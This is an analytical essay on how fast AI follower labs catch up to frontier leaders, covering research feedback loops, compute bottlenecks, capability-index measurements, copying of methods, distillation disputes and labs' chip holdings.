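A completely fixed lag between leader and follower is as unrealistic as complete sharing. AI that speeds up discovery can also help a follower implement and debug a method it has heard about. It can do less to shorten the wait for new chips or the weeks that a long training run takes. If research and copying both become ten times faster, the follower's lag is a tenth as long, but the leader progresses ten times as fast during it, so the capability lead is unchanged. The lead grows only if AI speeds up discovery more than copying.

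### When software progress accelerates by itself

The faster pace assumed so far could come from the research feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Some feedback already exists, but forecasters dispute whether it could become strong enough to keep accelerating progress without more chips or human researchers.

Ideas get harder to find, which slows research. Researchers make the easy improvements first, such as removing duplicated text from training data, and each later one takes more work. Economists measure this with the returns to research, the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If AI does the research, each doubling of efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much of it. When returns are above 1, this more than makes up for the added difficulty, so the next doubling arrives sooner. When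 they are below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the acceleration fades.

The table gives an illustrative example, assuming AI does all the research, chips stay fixed and the first doubling takes six months. The follower goes through the same process three months after the leader.

| Returns to research | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | Leader's efficiency compared with the follower's at the end |
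|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12.3 years | 1.07 times |
| 1 | 5 years | 1.4 times |
| 1.2 | 3.1 years | 2.6 times |
| 2 | 1.7 years | 32 times |

The lead is three months in every row. In the 0.8 row it ends up giving almost no advantage, while in the 2 row it lets the leader get 32 times as much AI work from the same number of chips.

The published estimates compared in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cover nearly the whole range. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, put returns between 1 and 4. Davidson and Thomas Houlden later gave a central figure of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, based on progress in computer vision. Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated 0.83 from computer chess, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated 1.89 from language models. Chess programs and image classifiers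 may be poor guides to frontier AI, but even the estimate from language models has a range of 1.07 to 3.21, which is consistent with either a mild or a drastic acceleration.

Tadepalli argues that a single number for returns can't show whether progress will accelerate by itself, because returns have to be above 1 on two measures. He calls these capability, the share of research tasks AI can do, and efficiency, how much of each task it can do with the same chips. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold up the rest of the research. If only capability improves, the lab has to spread the same chips over more tasks, and its workforce of automated researchers does not grow.

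Tadepalli's central estimate is 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold, and 1.07 for efficiency. He gets the efficiency figure by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research staff. The ranges around both estimates include values below 1. When he drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that the data are too noisy to treat this as the probability of an intelligence explosion.

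Most of the uncertainty is about how fast AI is becoming more efficient, and the evidence on this is very poor. Hans Gundlach and colleagues inferred from the prices of open models that efficiency improves 3.2-fold a year. In separate work, they retrained older designs and counted only the improvements that help at any scale, which gave about 9% a year. Tadepalli's central estimate therefore comes from pooling very different figures. His model also leaves out AI that chooses research directions better than any human, which could make the feedback stronger, and the chips needed for experiments, which could make it weaker.

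### Whether scarce compute stops the feedback

AI research needs experiments, so a lab with a million automated researchers and excellent ideas could still have to wait for chips to test those ideas. The dispute is about how far better thinking can replace compute, for instance by helping labs design smaller experiments or run only the most promising ones.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research staff and compute can replace each other, using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They compared how much research compute each company used per employee with the cost of staff relative to chips. If companies switch readily to chips when chips become relatively cheap, the two are largely interchangeable. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If it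 is above 1, more thinking can make up for a shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress however much thinking the lab can do.

The first version of the model put the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers at 2.58. Chips had become far cheaper relative to researchers, and the companies had responded by using much more compute per person. An intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips is at least possible under this estimate.

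Whitfill and Wu's second version counts experiments near the scale of the best current models instead of raw compute. Such experiments have become more expensive even as chips have become cheaper, because frontier models have grown so quickly. In this version, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. Software progress could then accelerate by itself only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced, which they consider fairly implausible.

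The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption matters most for the second version, where it implies that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed. They acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The −0.10 is therefore weak evidence for a bottleneck, although the basic worry about large experiments remains.

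In a middle case, extra thinking always increases research effort, but less than proportionally. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models research in general this way. It gives thinking a weight of 0.7, because labour accounts for around 70% of research spending, and gives physical work and equipment the remaining 0.3. With these weights, ten times as much thinking with the same equipment produces about five times as much research effort (10^0.7 ≈ 5). But a share of spending across all industries is weak evidence about AI research, where chips cost so much.

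Whitfill returned to the question with several other economists in 2026. In a note on that work from METR (2026), two of them list reasons an acceleration might stall, including shortages of data, experiments, and compute for training or running models. They found none of the evidence overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They are least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up the improvement of algorithms.

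Which lab benefits depends on whether experiments are the bottleneck or thinking can replace compute. If experiments are the bottleneck, a lab with the best model but few chips will run out of ways to use its advantage, and a rival with more chips can overtake it. If thinking can replace compute, the best model helps its owner build the next one even with fewer chips. AI that is good at choosing experiments would move the industry towards the second case.

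### How much AI speeds up research so far

In the February 2026 interview, Dario Amodei told Patel that coding models were speeding up work by perhaps 15% to 20% overall, up from about 5% six months earlier. He used these figures to explain why the top labs kept changing places. He expected the speed-up to keep growing as labs removed the remaining bottlenecks.

Some illustrative arithmetic supports his explanation. A lab that works 5% faster than a rival gains about 18 days in a year, and one that works 20% faster gains about ten weeks. But if AI is the source of the speed-up, these figures apply only if the rival gets no help from it. Even a large speed-up adds almost nothing to a calendar lead when everyone shares it. If the leader's models speed up its research by 20% and the rival's models speed up theirs by 15%, the leader gains only about 16 days a year.

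Later figures from the labs look far more dramatic. In mid-2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that AI was already speeding up the company's work but could not yet design its own successor unaided. According to *RSI Is the New AGI* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop), Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the first release of Claude Code, and code output per person had risen eightfold. Neither number measures research speed. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes which work a company chooses to do. Once code takes less effort to write, researchers will ask for code that was not worth writing before.

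METR's review inside Anthropic is more relevant because it looked at how fast the models themselves were improving. Globaia, a website that summarises the findings, reports that this pace had doubled compared with the period between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace to roughly 1.7 to 1.8 times its earlier level. AI contributed mainly by helping researchers, since models could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on their own.

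A rise from Amodei's 15–20% to about 75% in eight months would be very steep. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because one is a chief executive's impression and the other is an outside estimate with a wide range. The pace of progress can also nearly double with little help from the feedback loop, as it did in 2024 around the time reasoning models appeared, when AI was contributing very little to research by Amodei's account. Still, METR's estimate is the best available evidence that the loop now matters.

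It is much weaker evidence that the loop favours whoever is ahead. If Anthropic alone had a 75% speed-up, it would gain about nine months on its rivals every year. Yet its best public model was level with OpenAI's in November. OpenAI has probably had a similar speed-up. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) described how AI was driving the company's own research and said the company aimed to build an automated AI researcher. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI's spending on AI per researcher had accelerated sharply in late July, and guessed that this was when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

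### Keeping the best model off the market

When a lab sells its best model, competitors can buy it and get some of the same research speed-up. Amodei admitted to Patel that Anthropic was not perfectly good at stopping other AI companies from using its models internally. In Kokotajlo's analogy, a coding model that anyone can buy is part of the wind that pushes both the leading car and the one behind it.

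The leader can keep the model's help with research to itself by not releasing the model. Suppose an unreleased model lets the leader work at 1.75 times its old pace, while the models on sale let its rivals work at 1.2 times. After six months, the leader has made about 3.3 months more progress than its rivals, measured at the old pace. The rivals would need nearly three months to make that up at their new pace. The leader can also do research on the chips that would otherwise run the model for customers, and rivals cannot train their own models on the unreleased model's outputs.

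A company that withholds a new model mainly loses money. Anthropic takes in about $40 billion every six months at its current rate. It wouldn't lose all of that by withholding a new model, because it would still sell its older ones, but customers could move to a rival with a better model, and the rival could spend the revenue on chips. Christiano raised this objection when Kokotajlo first made his argument, saying that a company that refuses to sell its technology will fall further and further behind in compute.

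Kokotajlo had answered this in advance by pointing to DeepMind, which was losing about a billion dollars a year at its parent company's expense. He thought investors or a parent company could support a secretive leader for about five years. That was more plausible in 2019 than it is now. Anthropic has committed itself to $900.9 billion of spending, and few backers could cover that much without revenue. In discussion with his critics, Kokotajlo also recognized that in a fast-growing economy, people rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be too poor to do so a few years later. A government could more easily pay for a secret project by taxing the growing economy.

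A lab could also choose something between selling everything and selling nothing. Google sells the results of its search algorithms without revealing how they work. A lab could likewise sell AI services but forbid customers to use them for AI research, although Amodei's admission suggests that such a rule is hard to enforce. It could also delay each release by a few weeks or months. If Willison's guess is right, OpenAI's staff used Astra for at most about six weeks before the public could. A delay that short would produce only a small lead.

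A critic whom Willison quotes proposed that the lab with the top model agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. The critic accused Anthropic of doing the opposite by letting itself use its top model this way. The proposal would help followers, but it would not necessarily stop the frontier from advancing, as the critic thought it would by definition. The leader's researchers could continue with an older model, and a follower using the best one could overtake them. A company has little reason to accept such a rule unless a government imposes it.

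A lab might want a longer lead to give itself time to work on safety, not only for profit or power. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in its post that it did not yet know how to get safely all the way to AI that improves itself without people. A lab with a three-month calendar lead can pause for three months to work on this problem before a rival that keeps going catches up.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are 3 to 9 months behind. OpenBrain uses its best models to speed up its own research and keeps some of them from the public. If the gap stays the same length during a tenfold speed-up, it comes to represent 2.5 to 7.5 years of progress at the old rate. If most progress is public instead, the same speed-up shrinks the gap to between 9 and 27 days. Something close to the first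 case must hold for one company's decisions to matter as much as they do in the scenario.

In November 2026, the best public models of Anthropic and OpenAI were not 3 to 9 months apart, though either company may have had something better in private. In July, the group behind the scenario proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If everyone's research slowed, the leader's capability lead would shrink even if its rivals stayed the same number of months behind. At a tenth of today's pace, a nine-month lead would represent less progress than one month of research produces now.

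## How quickly followers catch up, and by what routes

Most measurements of the copying lag use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI fits one statistical model to results from more than 50 benchmarks. Each AI model gets a single capability score, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and a steep slope means a small gain in capability raises that score a lot. The scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out in September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the scale has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

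### How long the top model stays on top

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Epoch AI counted 17 more leaders up to June 2026. They stayed at the top for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest-lasting, OpenAI's o1, stayed for 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* offers two possible explanations: GPT-4 was an outlier that rivals needed a year to match, and competition has since become much fiercer.

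In the seven-week figure, a lead ends whenever another model scores higher, even if the difference is within the margin of error or both models come from the same company, so a company can stay ahead for longer. In Epoch's September 2026 data, for example, OpenAI had the top-scoring model on more than 90% of days between September 2024, when it released o1-mini, and June 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place. Google was ahead twice, each time for about three weeks at most. The leading model changed often but was usually OpenAI's, which only partly fits Patel's description of labs shifting around the podium.

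OpenAI's margins were thin, though. In late February 2026, the best released models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within 1.6 points of one another, which is about six weeks of progress. A company can apparently renew a small lead many times without widening it.

A score gap can be a poor guide to how long a rival needs to catch up. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with science, coding upgrades*. Epoch's newsletter of 11 November gave it a record 174, five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, that is about four months of progress (5 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3). By 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. OpenAI can't have copied Fable 5.2 in a week, since a large training run alone takes far longer, so its model must have been nearly finished when Fable 5.2 came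 out. The two labs had been working in parallel, and Anthropic looked months ahead for a few days because it released first.

Even the five points are uncertain, because an earlier post, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, three points below its November score. Epoch recalculates the index as it adds benchmarks and models, which probably explains the difference.

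### How far behind the other developers are

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, whereas customers can use a closed model only through its developer. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the frontier American ones are closed, so comparing open models with closed ones involves largely the same companies as comparing Chinese models with American ones. The table gives estimates from Epoch AI and from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The last row comes from Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* (2026).

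| Followers | Period | Lag | When a follower counts as level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 2023 to late 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Its ECI is within one point of the older American model's |
| Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | The older closed model is not clearly better on the ECI |
| Open-weight models | January to May 2026 | 6 months on average | Its ECI is strictly higher than the older closed model's |
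| Open-weight models, cyber skills | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | It does about as well on AISI's hacking tests |
| Open-weight models, cyber skills | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | It is level on Epoch's index of cyber skills |

The four-month figure understates how far followers lag, because the test for catching up was lenient. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark results and treated the open model as level if it won in at least 5% of the reruns. Open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, which fits a longer lag of about seven months at 14 points of progress a year.

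The Chinese average includes a long early delay, because no Chinese model beat GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after its release. It also stops in late 2025, when, according to Epoch AI, Chinese developers had still not passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. A more recent illustration is Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026. K3 scored 157.3 in Epoch's September data, which puts it about four and a half months behind under Epoch's one-point rule, since American models moved clearly past that score in early March.

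All of these figures are backward-looking, measuring how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. A calendar lead measures how long after a leader's release the follower will match it, which can be longer if the leader has recently sped up. The blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated both in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Looking backward, K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Looking forward, the trends of Moonshot and its Chinese rival Z.ai implied that they would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, nearly nine months after it came out, and the trend for Chinese models as a group implied 11 months. The forward-looking estimates are extrapolations from a few releases, but a follower's true distance from the frontier could be about twice the usual figures.

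### What the scores leave out

The measurements cover models that outsiders can test, and the best ones often reach outsiders late. According to the blogger scaling01, Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, though perhaps not the exact version that the company announced for selected users on 7 April. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI at 161, with a range of 158 to 166. Claude Fable 5 is at about the same level, but the public got it only in June, more than three months after Anthropic's staff first had a version of Mythos. American labs also test their models for safety more thoroughly before release, which scaling01 guesses could hide another month of their lead.

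Developers can also train for the tests. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because open-weight developers push harder to raise public scores. Kimi K3's standing depends heavily on the choice of benchmark. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, but the list included no serious mathematics and no tests of cyber skills or very long documents. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch runs itself, K3 was behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model. On Artificial Analysis's popular index, which gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, K3 was only about a month and a half behind, less than a third of the lag that scaling01 got from the ECI.

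A single score also hides differences between skills. GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind on software engineering, 164 to 167, by Lee's figures. Since coding makes up so much of AI research, the lab in second place overall could have had the model that was more useful for building the next one.

Matching a leader's score also doesn't mean matching its usefulness. The two models at the top of the index in November still failed Hong's test of whether they could do an Epoch employee's job. A new record may make little difference to most users, such as people drafting emails, though it matters a great deal to a mathematician. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, judged that Fable 5.2 would not be appreciably better than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, and recommended Fable 5.2 for hard, complex or long tasks.

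A follower's model may be the better value for tasks that the leader's model can also do. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later, cost $0.28. So the lag in months overstates the leader's advantage in ordinary work and probably understates it in the hardest work, where followers' public scores are least reliable.

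### Inventing independently

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how labs with roughly a tenth of a frontier lab's compute could still compete, as many Chinese and open-weight developers must. They can invent better methods, reproduce the leaders' methods, or train on the leaders' models. Each route helps them catch up only if they gain more than the leader does, because a tenfold difference in compute is still tenfold if both become twice as efficient.

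Only invention could take a follower past the frontier, since the other routes mainly help it get close. Scarcity plausibly encourages invention. A lab short of chips has to find ways to use fewer of them, and it loses less if a risky design fails because its training runs are small. A frontier lab, whose runs cost many times as much, will tend to use methods it trusts. DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose R1 model alarmed investors in early 2025, developed a design that reduces the memory a model needs while running, and a cheaper way to train models by trial and error.

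But new ideas have to be tested, which takes compute. AI labs spend most of their compute budgets on experiments rather than final training runs. Some inventions also give labs with more compute a bigger benefit. The Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, saves a larger share of compute in larger training runs. Google and OpenAI, both rich in compute, also produced modern Transformer-based language models, the rules for predicting how performance improves with scale, and reasoning models.

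That record doesn't prove that the inventors needed so much compute. They may have succeeded because they had more researchers and a head start, as the essay partly concedes. But the largest efficiency gain of recent years, reasoning, came from OpenAI, which counts against the idea that scarcity produces breakthroughs. Epoch AI concludes that labs with more compute probably have an advantage in invention. One good idea at a small lab could still overcome that advantage, at least until the leaders copied it.

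### Reproducing the leaders' ideas

Ideas spread from a leading lab when its researchers talk to friends elsewhere or change employers, and when outsiders work out a method from what the lab has published. Sometimes followers only need to learn that something is possible. After runners had tried for years to run a mile in under four minutes, one succeeded, and others soon did too. Similarly, a lab that sees a rival succeed can stop wondering whether an approach works and put all its effort into making it work.

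AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program that largely solved the problem of predicting protein shapes, is an unusually clear example of how quickly followers can catch up. A small academic team built its own version, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. The team knew the general architecture, but DeepMind had not yet published the details or the training methods. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90.2%, though the last ten points were presumably the hardest to gain. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much training compute.

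Reasoning models spread even faster. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 and explained little about how it worked. DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. It had an ECI of 139.7, above the early version of o1 and three points below the full one. R1 may have taken only a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess. The essay also repeats a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the basic method within about two weeks of the announcement. If that's true, most of the months that followed were spent turning a known method into a product.

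A follower that learned exactly how a new model worked on the day it came out would still need a new training run to use that knowledge. If that run took three months, the frontier would gain 3.5 points in the meantime at its recent pace, and more if research sped up but training runs did not.

Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. If copying gave them everything they needed to know, they could skip most of those experiments. Studies of other industries also suggest that firms benefit only moderately from each other's research. In one study, a 10% increase in research by companies working on similar technology raised a firm's market value by 2% to 3%, though market value is only an indirect measure of capability.

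Frontier labs can also reproduce followers' work. They can read followers' papers and fully inspect their open-weight models, whereas followers see only the outputs of a frontier lab's closed models. The more openly followers publish, the less they gain on the leader by reading the leader's papers.

The essay's scepticism applies to followers with far fewer chips. Anthropic and OpenAI have compute of roughly the same order of magnitude, so neither has to close a tenfold gap by copying the other. Copying only has to prevent one good idea from giving either lab a lasting lead, and the speed at which reasoning spread suggests that it can. This helps explain why the frontier labs stay within weeks of each other while other developers remain months behind.

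### Distillation

Distillation originally meant training a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives every possible next word. Most people now use the term more loosely, for training on text that a stronger model has written. A follower sends the stronger model many questions, collects its answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The follower gets some of the benefit of the leader's training run without paying for a similar one.

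Distillation is the one method that clearly helps followers more than leaders. A leader can use it to make cheaper versions of its own models, but has no stronger rival to learn from. How much followers gain is harder to establish. The clearest evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used its R1 model to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. These smaller models needed several times less compute in their initial training than ordinary models with the same scores on difficult science questions, and over a hundred times less than ordinary models with the same scores in competition mathematics.

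The smaller student models scored lower. In the table, active parameters are the adjustable numbers a model uses for each piece of text it produces.

| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 93.9% | 59.1% |
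| Student | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model kept most of the teacher's ability in mathematics but little of its ability in science, which was measured on a test where guessing scores about 25%. Someone who looked only at the mathematics scores would wrongly conclude that distillation transfers nearly everything.

Evidence across a wider range of skills suggests smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text. Distillation was only part of the method, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on its saving. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from, and in direct comparisons people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do noticeably worse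 on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge. The two cases measure different savings, one in training text and the other in parameters, but together they weakly support a saving of several times, less than the tenfold saving that followers would need.

A follower doesn't need much text to train on another model's outputs. DeepSeek trained its student models on about 800,000 examples of roughly 5,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), or 4 billion tokens in total. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. At Nathan Lambert's suggested figure of 10,000 tokens per exchange, that comes to 100 billion tokens, or 25 times what DeepSeek used for its student models. Lambert thought this much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training.

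But Lambert also pointed out that a student model can't learn everything by imitation. To reason well in many different settings, a model usually has to practise in them at large scale and learn from its own mistakes. Distillation gives the follower a much better starting point, but the follower still has to build those practice environments and pay for the compute.

If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs by a factor of four, a tenfold compute disadvantage acts like a 2.5-fold one. Davidson estimated that effective compute had been growing about tenfold a year, and at that rate a factor of four is worth about seven months. On these assumptions, the average Chinese lag of seven months would double without distillation. The factor of four is only a guess within Epoch's "several-fold", so distillation could easily be worth three months or nine.

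### The dispute over distillation in 2026

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, 2026). Chinese officials had defended the practice as a standard technique in talks that July (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, 2026). Developers do use it widely, and it isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using model outputs to build competing models.

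People also disagree about how much distillation matters. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Epoch's evidence fits the second description better, because a severalfold saving is large but doesn't account for all of the narrowing.

scaling01 looked for signs of distillation in the pace of progress. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since about August to October 2025, despite having less compute. That is what large-scale distillation might look like. It could equally come from training for well-known tests, from the fact that followers already know which direction works, or from the blogger's having picked out the two Chinese labs that were improving fastest. The same comparison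 on the ECI shows no sign that Chinese models will overtake American ones. Another approach compares the words and phrases that models overuse, and some people have concluded from it that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's models to training on Google's. Epoch AI was unsure how much weight such evidence deserves, and so far nobody outside the companies can tell how much of a given model's ability came from a rival's.

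### What leaders can do to lengthen the lag

A leader can try to detect distillers and cut them off. Ten million exchanges from one company should be noticeable, if the lab can link the accounts. A more careful follower would be much harder to find. At Lambert's figure, DeepSeek's 4 billion tokens would take 400,000 exchanges. If these were spread over a thousand accounts, each would make 400, which a busy programmer could exceed in a month. Blocking can therefore raise a distiller's costs and limit how much it collects, but it probably can't stop a patient one.

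Restricting who may use a model is more effective, because followers can't train on outputs they never see. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public but reserved Mythos 5.2, a version without the same safeguards, for vetted groups (Linford 2026, *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*). Like withholding a model altogether, restricting access costs revenue. It also works only while every lab with a comparable model does the same, since distillers can switch to any comparable model that is sold to everybody.

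Leaders can slow followers for a while by publishing less. OpenAI explained little about o1, but rivals had reasoning models within months. Secrecy probably works better for the many small improvements that make a training run succeed than for a single big idea, because rivals can recognise a big idea from the product but may never learn that the small ones exist.

A leader can also build models that followers lack the chips to imitate, which, unlike blocking accounts, doesn't depend on catching anyone. Distilled models lose ability as they get smaller, and according to the essay, a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher would be very unlikely to keep the same broad skills. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and scaling01 repeats a rumour that Mythos has about 10 trillion. If frontier models keep growing, a follower will need more compute both to learn from them and to hold what it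 learns. More compute also lets a leader run more copies of its best model on its own research, which Epoch AI expects to start mattering more within a few years.

### Whether the lag has grown or shrunk

The time followers take to catch up fell most clearly early on. GPT-4 kept its lead for a year, and no model since has kept one for even four months. China's developers are also closer than they were in early 2024, when they had no model comparable to GPT-4. Since then, it has been much less clear whether the gap is shrinking. Epoch AI found open-weight models about three months and 7 points behind on average between January 2023 and October 2025, and in the first five months of 2026 they were four months and 8 points behind. A different mix of releases could easily produce such a slight increase. K3's lag of four to five months in July was near the short end of the Chinese range, but earlier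 in the year Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, had said that the gap with American AI might be widening.

The frontier has advanced more than twice as fast since late 2024 as it did before reasoning models, and followers have sped up enough to stay roughly the same number of months behind. If that lag holds, the next acceleration will leave them further behind in capability.

This may already be starting in cyber skills. AISI found that open-weight models had been 6 to 10 months behind through most of 2025. In mid-2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched closed models 4 months older when tested on short tasks, but it was nearly 7 months behind on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, judged GLM-5.2 probably the best open-weight model for cyber skills at its release but significantly less capable than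 the strongest closed American ones. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By October the best open-weight model was Z.ai's next version, GLM-5.3, which Epoch AI put 6 to 7 months behind. Epoch used a different test, so the lag may not have grown, but GLM-5.3 had not reached the level of those April models.

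## Compute: what an early advantage buys and how fast it fades

Many of the developers who trail the frontier by four to seven months have only about a tenth of a frontier lab's compute. That is a short lag for such a large shortage, so it isn't obvious what frontier labs gain from the other nine-tenths.

### How chips turn into an advantage

A lab uses chips to run experiments, train new models and run finished models for customers (inference). In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research, including training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, research took the larger share. Most chips can do any of these jobs, so a lab whose products suddenly become popular may have to choose between turning customers away and delaying its next model.

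The returns from experiments and training are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of compute adds about the same capability. A lab that goes from 1 million chips to 2 million gains about as much as one that goes from 2 million to 4 million, although the second lab adds twice as many chips. Whitfill and colleagues' theory is similar in that it ties progress to the growth rate of compute.

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 points a year, while OpenAI's compute has roughly quadrupled, or doubled twice, each year. If compute accounted for the whole rise, each doubling would add about 7 points. The true figure is probably lower, because researchers' ideas also contributed.

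Inference works differently because twice as many chips can serve about twice as many users. When customers want more than the labs can supply, revenue therefore grows roughly in line with compute. Demand exceeded supply in 2026. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes AI companies tightening their usage limits and Anthropic, whose coding tool had been the clear favourite, suffering frequent outages. In such a market, a lab can lose sales for lack of chips even if its model is the best.

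### What the five largest American labs use

Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI (2026) converts other chips by comparing how many 8-bit calculations each can theoretically do per second. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The table's figures for 2024 come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and the last column divides one central estimate by the other. SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI lab, formerly xAI and now part of the rocket company SpaceX.

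| Lab | December 2024 (H100-equivalents) | December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range for December 2025 | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 4.5 times |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 3.8 times |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 5.7 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 4.0 times |
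| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 3.0 times |

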